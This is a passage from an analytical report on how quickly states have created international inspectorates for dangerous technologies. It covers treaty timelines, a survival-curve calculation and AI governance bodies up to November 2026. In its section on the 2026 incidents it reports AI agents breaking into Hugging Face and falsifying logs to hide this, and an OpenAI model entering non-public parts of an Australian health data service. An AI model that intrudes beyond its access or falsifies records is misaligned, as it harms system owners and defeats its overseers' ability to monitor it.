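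The same assembly changed older rules more quickly. A working group began revising the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, in November 2022. The assembly adopted the amendments in June 2024, and they entered into force in September 2025. No country had to ratify them, because amendments bind every member that does not opt out in time. The United States opted out without delaying anyone else. As with the IAEA after Iraq, the quickest response to the shock was to strengthen what already existed.

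### Why the talks stalled

| Subject | First proposal | Forum and decision rule | What exists in November 2026 | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Russian resolution, 1998 | UN groups, consensus | Permanent forum and voluntary norms | 27 to the forum, 28 without a treaty |
| Autonomous weapons | Agreement to hold expert talks, 2013 | CCW, consensus | Draft elements and a mandate until 2028 | 13 |
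| Weapons in space | Soviet draft treaty, 1981 | Conference on Disarmament and UN groups, consensus | Voluntary pledges and a working group | 45 |
| Pandemics | European proposal, 2020 | WHO, consensus in practice although two-thirds could adopt a treaty | Adopted agreement that nobody can sign yet | 6 |

Campaigners mostly blame the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" it, and the November conference gives that charge some support. Yet in 1995 CCW states banned lasers designed to blind people under the same rule, about a year after the CCW's experts took up the subject. No army depended on those lasers, and the United States dropped its opposition shortly before the conference. The rule lets a single government block an agreement, but it does no harm when no government objects strongly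 enough to do so.

Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate outside the existing forum. After talks in the CCW stalled, Norway started a separate process on cluster munitions in February 2007, and governments agreed on a ban in May 2008. That took 15 months, the same figure that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch gave in Geneva for how quickly states can agree on a treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. The CCW itself adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. The protocol did not ban any weapon, but Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying *The Guardian*, leaves it out when it says that the CCW has adopted no new weapons law in 30 years.

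Hostility between Russia and the West, especially since the invasion of Ukraine, is another plausible cause, but it did not prevent a UN treaty on cybercrime. The General Assembly began work on the treaty in December 2019 on a Russian proposal and adopted it without a vote in December 2024, almost three years into the war. Negotiators could have decided by a two-thirds majority, which made blocking less useful. The subject was also easier, because the treaty deals with criminals and sharing evidence and does not limit what governments' own hackers may do.

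The Outer Space Treaty shows that governments can ban what they cannot define or verify, though they often say otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union presented drafts in June 1966 and signed the treaty the following January, although neither could look inside the other's satellites and the text does not define a weapon of mass destruction. Both already had missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons better than a satellite could. Problems of definition and verification are real, but they seem to matter most when a government wants to keep the weapon.

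A lack of urgency might explain the slow talks on space, where no attack has yet killed anyone, but the pandemic talks were also slow, even though they followed one of the worst disasters since 1945. COVID-19 led states to start negotiating within two years, but they still had to agree on who would pay for vaccines and who would get them first.

The remaining explanation is that leading states do not want to give up something they value. In the pandemic talks this is control over vaccines and data, and in the other three it is military freedom. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts against a simple version of this explanation, since the United States and the Soviet Union had the world's largest stocks and agreed to destroy them. They valued those stocks less by then, but that reply is nearly circular if the only evidence of what a government values is what it refuses to give up.

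A better sign is whether leading states limit themselves before the talks succeed. The United States gave up biological weapons before the BWC, the two superpowers agreed to cut their chemical stocks before the CWC, and Russia and the United States had stopped nuclear testing before the test ban talks opened. No leading military power has publicly given up a major cyber or autonomous weapons programme. In space, the United States did limit itself in 2022 by promising not to carry out destructive missile tests, but Russia and China have not made the same promise.

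## From cases to rates: what larger samples and a simple calculation show

The case histories explain why particular talks were fast or slow, but an explanation that fits one case may not fit another. Political scientists and economists have looked for general patterns by timing many negotiations. Their samples are much larger than the handful of bodies that govern dangerous technologies, but many of the agreements concern trade and other subjects that have little to do with weapons. A rate can also be calculated from the cases dated so far, provided the failures are counted too.

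### What slows a negotiation down

Until the 2000s scholars had very little data on how states bargain over multilateral agreements. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a database of 170 agreements to fill the gap. It records how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. The recorded length excludes the wait for ratifications.

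Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used 168 agreements to test what affects how long negotiations take. She found that when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, talks were longer on security matters and shorter on other subjects. Governments may leave the first proposal to these organizations on security problems that no government wants to lead on, so the finding does not prove that the organizations slow security talks down.

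The number of parties has a clearer effect, at least in trade. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They measured the time from the announcement that talks would take place to the announcement of a deal, and found an average of 28 months. To separate the causes they used a Cox model, a standard tool for durations:

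h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard, the rate at which talks still under way at time t reach a deal. The baseline h₀(t) is the same for all talks, and each factor x raises or lowers the hazard according to its coefficient β. For the natural logarithm of the number of partners, β was −0.642, so doubling the number of partners multiplies the hazard by 2^−0.642, or about 0.64. Talks with twice as many partners are thus about 36 per cent less likely to reach a deal at any given moment. Talks between countries in different regions had about half the hazard of talks within one region. Richer countries and countries more open to trade finished sooner, while the participation of the United States or the European Union made no measurable difference.

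The slow pace of worldwide trade talks prompted Moser and Rose's study. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months, and the Doha Round, with 153, was still unfinished after 123 months when they wrote. But the pattern is less regular than they suggest. In 1950–51, 38 governments finished in seven months, while the next two rounds, with only 26 governments each, took 16 and 22 months. Something besides the number of participants must have changed, and the growing difficulty of the subjects is a likely cause.

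Other trade studies support that. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that agreements with more provisions beyond ordinary tariff cuts take significantly longer to negotiate and to ratify. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, examined 198 trade negotiations since 1990 and found that democratic governments became more reluctant to commit when a deal went well beyond what they had accepted before. Services, investment and intellectual property were especially difficult.

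Among inspectorates, the ambition of the plan and the state of relations between the countries seem to matter more than the number of countries involved. Argentina and Brazil took six years to create a two-member agency. Euratom's six founders took less than three, and a conference of 82 states approved the IAEA's statute within three years of Eisenhower's speech. It is also hard to say how many parties a negotiation really has when a small group drafts the text.

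### Why permanent agreements take longer

Negotiators can also affect the speed of talks by deciding how long an agreement will last. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term.

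Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) provides the theory behind this result. Fearon divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over the terms, then have to keep to them. He models the second phase as a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains from cheating once but loses if the other retaliates by ceasing to cooperate. If both expect to deal with each other for a long time, each has more to lose from retaliation, so the agreement is easier to enforce. But they will also have to live with its terms for longer, which gives them more reason to hold out for better ones and can delay the agreement.

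Bearce and colleagues conclude that negotiators can choose between a quicker deal and a more durable one. But an end date may not halve the length of every negotiation. Governments may put end dates mainly on agreements that were easier to begin with, and a random sample does not correct for that. The NPT originally had a limited term, yet it took almost ten years from the Irish proposal to signature.

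### Most arms control treaties have little or no inspection

For treaties about weapons, the larger samples show more about verification than about speed. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, taken from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the two middle levels, states either report on themselves without being checked or can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight and contains nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, more than any other level.

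New agreements with independent verification were also concentrated in the 1990s. Wan and colleagues count 17 in that decade, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and some of the coding is open to dispute. For example, it lists the SALT agreements among the achievements of independent inspection, although the two superpowers checked those limits with their own satellites. But a few doubtful cases would not remove the drop from 17 to none. The count also does not measure how often governments tried, because the database includes only concluded agreements. It therefore omits the BWC protocol, which collapsed at the start of the 2000s.

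Wan and colleagues think that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, and that this time has passed. But Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 diplomats and other experts for *Evolution of Treaties* and concluded that trust makes talks easier but governments can do without it if a treaty serves their interests. The SALT agreements support his view. He agrees, however, that inspection makes a treaty harder to conclude, and his interviewees described the chemical weapons treaty, which requires extensive inspection, as close to a miracle.

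Bennett also lists when ten treaties were officially proposed and when they entered into force, though he gives no proposal date for New START. For the other nine, the median time from proposal to entry into force is 5.7 years, the time the BWC took. The slowest three, the NPT, the CWC and the CTBT, are the only ones of the nine with dedicated verification. New START also had dedicated verification and was probably quick, but it had only two parties, which had been inspecting each other for years.

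This median is probably too short. Bennett chose his ten from 35 concluded treaties, partly because many states had joined and obeyed them, so his list could not contain a failure. Some of his starting dates are also too late. He dates the first suggestion of the Limited Test Ban Treaty to 1963, the year states signed it, but the Soviet Union had proposed an end to testing in 1955.

### The dated cases side by side

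The next table covers ten attempts to create a standing body that would check compliance with limits on a dangerous technology. Each duration runs from the governmental proposal or mandate that opened the attempt, or from the first talks where no such date is clear. For attempts still open, it runs to November 2026.

| Attempt | Clock starts | Years to signature | Years to entry into force | Outcome |
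|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | November 1945 | – | – | Failed after about 1 year |
| IAEA | December 1953 | 2.9 | 3.6 | In force |
| Euratom | June 1955 | 1.8 | 2.6 | In force |
| Test-ban inspections, first attempt | Autumn 1958 | – | – | Dropped after 4.8 years |
| OPANAL | April 1963 | 3.8 | 6.0 | In force |
| OPCW | March 1980 | 12.8 | 17.1 | In force |
| ABACC | November 1985 | 5.7 | 6.0 | In force |
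| BWC protocol | September 1991 | – | – | Failed after 9.8 years |
| CTBTO | January 1994 | 2.7 | – | Not in force after 32.8 years |
| BWC working group | December 2022 | – | – | Open after 3.9 years |

Some of these choices are debatable. OPANAL leaves routine inspection to the IAEA, and the current BWC working group may produce only another working group on verification. UNSCOM is missing because the Security Council imposed it on a defeated country. The comprehensive test ban talks that ended in 1980 could count as another failure.

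The six attempts that reached signature took a median of just over three years. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) gives a similar estimate of four years for a signed AI agreement after a moment of widespread alarm. The five treaties in force took a median of six years.

Informal arrangements were much faster.

| Arrangement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
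|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Australian suggestion, April 1985 | First meeting, June 1985 | 0.2 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | American proposal, March 1974 | Guidelines, November 1975 | 1.6 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Decision to replace COCOM, November 1993 | Basic document, July 1996 | 2.7 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | First talks, 1982 or 1983 | Guidelines, April 1987 | About 4.2 |

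The median time for these four is just over two years. Adding the Financial Action Task Force, which took nine months, and the Financial Stability Board, which took about five months, would cut the median to a little over one year. The Australia Group's figure makes it look faster than it was, because it counts only the time to the first meeting, which agreed on almost nothing.

All these medians cover only successes. The table also lists the failures for inspectorates, but nobody seems to have kept a similar list of supplier groups that governments proposed and then abandoned.

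### Working out a survival curve

Statisticians have a standard way to include unfinished cases. A survival curve, S(t), gives the estimated share of attempts that still have no body after t years. The usual formula, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, is

S(t) = Π(1 − d/n)

At each time when one or more bodies enter into force, d is the number that do so and n is the number of attempts still without a body just before. The symbol Π means multiplying the fractions for all such times up to t. An open attempt counts in n until observation of it ends.

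Failed attempts, by contrast, have to stay in n permanently if we want to find the share of all attempts that succeed. Removing one when it collapses would assume that it could still have succeeded at the same rate as the others, which is wrong because nobody was working on it any more.

The calculation below treats the CTBTO as open, because its treaty is not in force.

| Years since start | Event | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
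|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Euratom enters into force | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3.6 | IAEA enters into force | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 3.9 | BWC working group drops out, still open | – | 0 | – | 0.80 |
| 6.0 | OPANAL and ABACC enter into force | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 0.57 |
| 17.1 | OPCW enters into force | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.46 |

The estimated chance that an attempt leads to a body in force is 20 per cent within five years, 43 per cent within ten and 54 per cent within twenty. The estimated median time is 17.1 years.

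The same method applied to signature dates gives 40 per cent for signature within five years, twice the figure for entry into force, because the test-ban and Latin American treaties were both ready for signature by then.

### One case can move the median by eleven years

If the test-ban commission counts as a body that states formed in November 1996, it adds a success after 2.8 years. The first three steps become 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8, which multiply to 0.70, and the step at six years becomes 4/6. The chance of success within five years therefore rises from 20 to 30 per cent, and the median time to success falls from 17.1 years to 6.0.

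That change comes from a single line in the table. It also involves a looser definition of success, which would give earlier dates to the IAEA and the OPCW, since both had preparatory commissions well before their treaties entered into force. Those earlier dates would not change the five-year figure, because the IAEA already counts as a success within five years and the OPCW would still be far too late.

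Other decisions about counting matter just as much. The following table applies five rules to the same history.

| Rule | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stay in the count, CTBTO open | 20% | 43% | 54% | 17.1 |
| Failures stay in the count, CTBTO formed in 1996 | 30% | 53% | 65% | 6.0 |
| Failures drop out when they collapse, CTBTO open | 22% | 53% | 77% | 6.0 |
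| Only treaties now in force | 40% | 80% | 100% | 6.0 |
| One continuous effort for each subject | 14% | 43% | 57% | 11.7 |

The fourth row shows the effect of mistakenly counting only the attempts that succeeded. This doubles the apparent chance of success within five years and nearly doubles it within ten. Studies of how long trade agreements take to negotiate have the same weakness. Moser and Rose, for example, included only signed agreements, so their average of 28 months applies only to successful talks.

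The last row counts repeated attempts at the same goal as one effort. The failed plan of 1946 and the IAEA become a single effort that took 11.7 years, the chemical weapons talks start in 1968 and the test-ban talks in 1954, and the two biological weapons attempts become one that began in 1991 and is still unfinished. That leaves seven efforts, and only Euratom finished within five years. This way of counting suits a forecast that starts when a government first raises a subject, while the first two rows suit a forecast about a particular round of talks.

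A wider list would also lower the rates. Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted 13 years, and talks on weapons in space have lasted 45. They are not among the ten because nobody has focused them on founding an inspectorate. Adding them to the first row as open attempts would cut the five-year rate to 17 per cent and the ten-year rate to 35 per cent.

### How uncertain ten cases are

Even if every entry in the table were beyond dispute, ten attempts would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. Two successes out of ten within five years give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 per cent for the true chance of success. Counting the test-ban commission as a third success raises the estimate from 20 to 30 per cent and shifts the interval to about 7 to 65 per cent. That ten-point difference is small compared with the width of either interval.

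These intervals are still too narrow because the calculation treats the attempts as independent. OPANAL and ABACC could rely on the IAEA's inspectors and methods. The end of the Cold War helped both the chemical weapons treaty and the test ban. Because the first plan for atomic energy failed, governments asked for less in the second. Ten linked cases provide less information than ten independent ones, and there is no obvious way to work out how much less.

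Another problem is that governments do not begin talks at random. Lechner and Wüthrich found that countries were more likely to open trade talks with partners whose earlier agreements resembled their own. If governments choose security talks in a similar way, the recorded attempts are those that looked relatively promising, and the true rate for a subject governments have so far avoided is lower than the recorded rate. The bias could also run the other way, since governments sometimes open security talks under public pressure without wanting an agreement. For inspectorates the first effect seems more likely, because a government usually has to give something up to make a serious proposal for inspection.

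### Counting foundings per year

A second kind of rate measures how often states create a body of any kind, without tracking individual attempts. In the 81.3 years between August 1945 and November 2026, states agreed to create six bodies to check compliance: the IAEA, Euratom, OPANAL, ABACC, the test-ban commission and the OPCW. The rate (λ) is 6 divided by 81.3, or about 0.074 a year, which is roughly one body every thirteen or fourteen years.

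If such foundings happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

At a rate of 0.074 events per year, the probability of at least one event in five years is 1 − exp(−0.074 × 5), or about 31 per cent. With only six events, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 13 to 55 per cent. Adding UNSCOM and the four export-control groups brings the count to eleven and raises the five-year probability to about 49 per cent.

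The 31 per cent is the chance that states will found at least one inspectorate for *any* dangerous technology within five years, whether or not talks on it have begun. It therefore measures something different from the 20 to 30 per cent from the survival curve, although the figures are similar. The six bodies cover nuclear material, nuclear tests and chemical weapons, and the next could as easily deal with biology or with something nobody is discussing yet. To get a figure for one technology, λ has to be multiplied by the probability that the next body will be for that technology. If that probability were one in five, the five-year chance would fall to about 7 per cent.

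The survival curve, by contrast, takes a chosen technology and assumes that governments have already begun a serious attempt to create a body, so it is too optimistic where they have not. A forecaster who knows that talks have opened should use the curve. If it is unclear whether talks will open, the forecaster first has to estimate how likely that is and then allow less time for the talks themselves, since talks that start in two years have only three years left in a five-year forecast.

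The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. The IAEA and Euratom came into being within six months of each other, and ABACC, the test-ban commission and the OPCW all date from 1991 to 1997. States have founded no other inspectorate of this kind since April 1997. At a constant rate of 0.074 a year, a gap of almost thirty years has a probability of about 11 per cent, so it could be chance. But a much larger sample, of verified agreements, also shows a sharp fall after the 1990s. The long-run average therefore looks too high for present conditions.

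## International bodies for AI, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, states have created several international bodies for AI and one treaty, most of them in about two years or less. None of these can make a company or government open its AI models to foreign inspectors, and states have not yet tried to negotiate an inspectorate that could.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France made the first proposal in June 2018. Just before the G7 summit in Quebec, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced plans for an international group to study AI. In December they published a mandate for the group and called it the International Panel on AI, a name that recalled the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

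The United States was the only G7 government to hold out. American officials worried that the panel would burden companies and duplicate the work of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies that was already writing principles for AI. The founders changed the name to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and agreed that the OECD would host its secretariat. The United States joined in May 2020, partly to counter China's influence over the technology. Fifteen members launched GPAI on 15 June 2020, 24 months after the first announcement.

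GPAI was a forum whose expert centres in Montreal and Paris ran research projects. It could not set rules for anyone, and China was never a member. In July 2024 the members merged it with the OECD's AI programme and kept the name. Governments did not have to ratify a treaty or admit inspectors to join GPAI, so its founders probably spent much of those two years persuading one government to join.

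### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization that is separate from the European Union, negotiated a treaty. In September 2019 its governments set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. A second committee began work on the text in April 2022 and finished in March 2024. The Council's 46 members took part, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel. China was not involved, and the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022.

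The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, five years after the first committee's mandate and 29 months after drafting began. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party can apply the rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Parties report on their own compliance to a conference of all the parties, which has no inspectors.

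The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including three members of the Council, have ratified it. No single state can veto this. But no signatory had ratified it a year after it opened for signature, so it could not enter into force until at least 16 months after opening. Fear of inspection or of losing military secrets is unlikely to explain the delay, since the convention exposes states to neither.

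### The G7 code and the safety institutes

Governments paid much more attention to AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, and by 30 October they had published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code took five months, but the OECD did not open a system for companies to report how they follow it until February 2025.

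In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each announced a national AI safety institute, a government team that tests the most capable models. In May 2024 ten governments and the EU agreed in Seoul to connect such institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November.

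The network is a forum where national testing institutes compare methods and try them out on the same models. The institutes come closer to inspection than anything else in AI, because their staff examine models directly, sometimes before release. But each institute works for its own government, and no treaty gives it access to foreign companies.

Their purpose also changed quickly. In February 2025 Britain renamed its team the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security. That June the American team became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new tasks included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. No treaty fixed the network's purpose, so the members could make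 these changes as easily as they had started the network.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body of 39 experts on AI governance. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but not yet an AI agency. A few days later governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised to set up both.

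The General Assembly settled the details of the panel on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The panel's 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The term began 17 months after the compact, about the time the IPCC took to get from a formal request to its first meeting. Counting from the appointment of the advisory body adds almost 11 months.

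The panel assesses evidence, and its experts serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, beginning in Geneva in July 2026, when the panel's first report was due. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

### China's organization

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI. Mills reports that it launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries.

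If that is right, the organization took twelve months to get from proposal to signature, less than half the time the IAEA took. But a short report on a small news site is weak evidence. The number of signatures also does not show whether the organization has staff, a budget, or a founding text that is in force. China's original proposal did not include inspections, so the organization should count as a forum until there is evidence that it can do more.

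| Body or agreement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Canadian–French announcement, June 2018 | Launch, June 2020 | 24 | Forum |
| Council of Europe convention | Study committee, September 2019 | Signature, September 2024 | 60 | Rules that parties apply themselves |
| G7 code of conduct | Hiroshima summit, May 2023 | Publication, October 2023 | 5 | Voluntary standards for companies |
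| Network of safety institutes | Seoul statement, May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 | Forum for national testers |
| UN scientific panel | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Term begins, February 2026 | 17 | Assessment only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | Reported launch, July 2026 | 12 | Probably a forum |

The table contains only attempts that made some progress, so it cannot give a success rate. It does show that governments can set up a forum for AI about as quickly as they set up the faster bodies of earlier decades.

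### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models did this during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said this happened in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, when one of its models entered parts of a Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

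These incidents did far less harm than the events that led to earlier agreements, such as the bombing of Hiroshima or the sarin attack near Damascus. But they showed that an AI system could break into a foreign government's computers without anyone ordering an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if AI agents from the United States or China got into sensitive infrastructure in the other country, it is unclear how the first government would convince the second that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

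The breaches explain only some of what governments did that autumn. China had proposed its organization a year earlier. In May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, Beijing had also confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with Washington (SCMP, 2026). The breaches better explain two newer ideas, a channel for reporting AI incidents and an international body that could help verify safety rules.

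### The Norwegian–Finnish declaration

On 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a declaration during the UN General Assembly. Twenty-two states signed it, according to DCNews, a Romanian outlet that relays Politico. The EU also joined, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026).

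The declaration asks companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to agree on common standards and tell each other about serious incidents. It does not call for a halt or slowdown in research.

The declaration also proposes that UN members work towards a new institution. A News reports that this body could set standards, facilitate verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Støre compared it to the IAEA. But "facilitate verification" could mean anything from running inspections to publishing advice on them, and the declaration does not specify which inspectors would have access to which sites.

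The initiators cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for urgency. Støre also said he was responding to concerns from people at AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had separately warned of severe consequences if development did not slow.

The United States and China, home to most of the companies that build frontier models, did not sign. Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign either, though the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported the plan. Stubb preferred an IAEA-like agency within the UN, but wanted to leave other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN link. DCNews took this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organization. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the subject, since both groups are smaller and more focused than the UN.

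### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore signed the declaration too, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further in a speech to the General Assembly on 26 September. He said states should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested that they might need an institution to set common technical standards, and gave the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. President Erdoğan of Turkey called for a common legal framework in his speech.

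Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a pause, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong.

Garekar compares the idea to the UN's climate convention. Like the ozone convention, a framework could let governments sign before they knew what later rules would cost. However, Singapore has only suggested exploring the idea and has not offered a draft text, and a framework convention might not include inspectors.

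### The American and Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but did not hold a second round of talks while President Biden was in office. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented Chinese officials in Manhattan with a proposal for an AI incident alert system. He left export controls on computer chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wallstreetcn reports that during the same round of trade talks, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI.

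Trump and Xi endorsed the results at their Washington summit later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says the next exchange will take place "by November", while the Chinese text calls it AI and says "in November".

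By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be before they report it, or what the other side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks each government would first need its own system requiring companies to report incidents. A government cannot warn another about a breach that its own companies have not disclosed.

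The two sides planned to work on some of these gaps in the next round. Bessent expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of important decisions. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a Chinese state media account, listed common definitions of a major risk and deadlines for reporting incidents, and called for consequences if a side failed to report. Such consequences would turn the channel into an agreement with obligations, but the published statements do not contain any.

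Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account says AI should remain under human control but does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

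Trump also said that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive. When asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad.

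The two governments carried out the first part of their plan, the September talks, about four months after confirming it. The November exchange was set for the 27th, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, but no confirmed account of it is available yet, so this report lists it as scheduled. Because the dialogue has no staff of its own, it is not an international body, and neither government has suggested turning it into one.

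### The November vote at the United Nations

On 24 November a committee of the General Assembly voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to 72news, a Russian site relaying TASS, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and China, India and Brazil voted for it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42.

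The resolution excludes military uses of AI. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), it also opposes control of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. The United States and the EU objected to the resolution. Russia's deputy ambassador said Western resistance was strongest on technology sharing and development aid, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

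The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December. Approving it would not create a new body or give existing ones more power. But the vote shows that even a resolution about a forum for non-military AI can divide governments. As they did with the chemical weapons treaty and the IAEA, many developing countries want access to the technology as part of any agreement to govern it.

The American and Chinese governments had also taken opposite positions at a Security Council meeting in September. According to CNews, the American representative firmly rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organizations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view helped some major powers try to keep their technological lead.

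Each government's position suits its own interests. Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead in AI and intended to stay ahead, and he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". China wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak, and a country that is behind has less to lose from limits on the leader. China has not said whether it would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories or data centres, so its support for global governance is not yet evidence that it would accept an inspectorate.

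### How far an AI inspectorate has got

The first of the six dates, the trigger event, has arguably passed. The July breach made Norway, Finland and the states that joined them treat the danger as urgent, and it probably helped persuade the United States and China to plan an incident channel. It did not persuade the American government to accept international regulation. If a trigger event has to persuade the leading powers to accept such regulation, AI has not had one yet.

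The second date, the first governmental proposal, is probably 21 September 2026, the date of the Norwegian–Finnish declaration. The declaration came from governments and mentioned verification, though a strict reader could object that it did not clearly propose inspectors. Guterres had said in June 2023 that he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but he was speaking as head of the UN secretariat, and no government had tabled a plan.

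The declaration came about ten weeks after the breach, while the first proposal for a UN commission on atomic energy came fourteen weeks after Hiroshima. However, the governments that had built the bomb made the 1945 proposal, and none of the governments that lead in frontier AI has proposed an inspectorate for it.

| Date | Status for an AI inspectorate in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger event | Arguably passed, July 2026 |
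| First governmental proposal | Probably passed, 21 September 2026 |
| Start of talks | Not reached |
| Signature | Not reached |
| Entry into force | Not reached |
| First inspection | Not reached |

Formal talks have not started, because no government has yet authorized delegates to negotiate an inspectorate.

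## Would AI be faster or slower than the precedents

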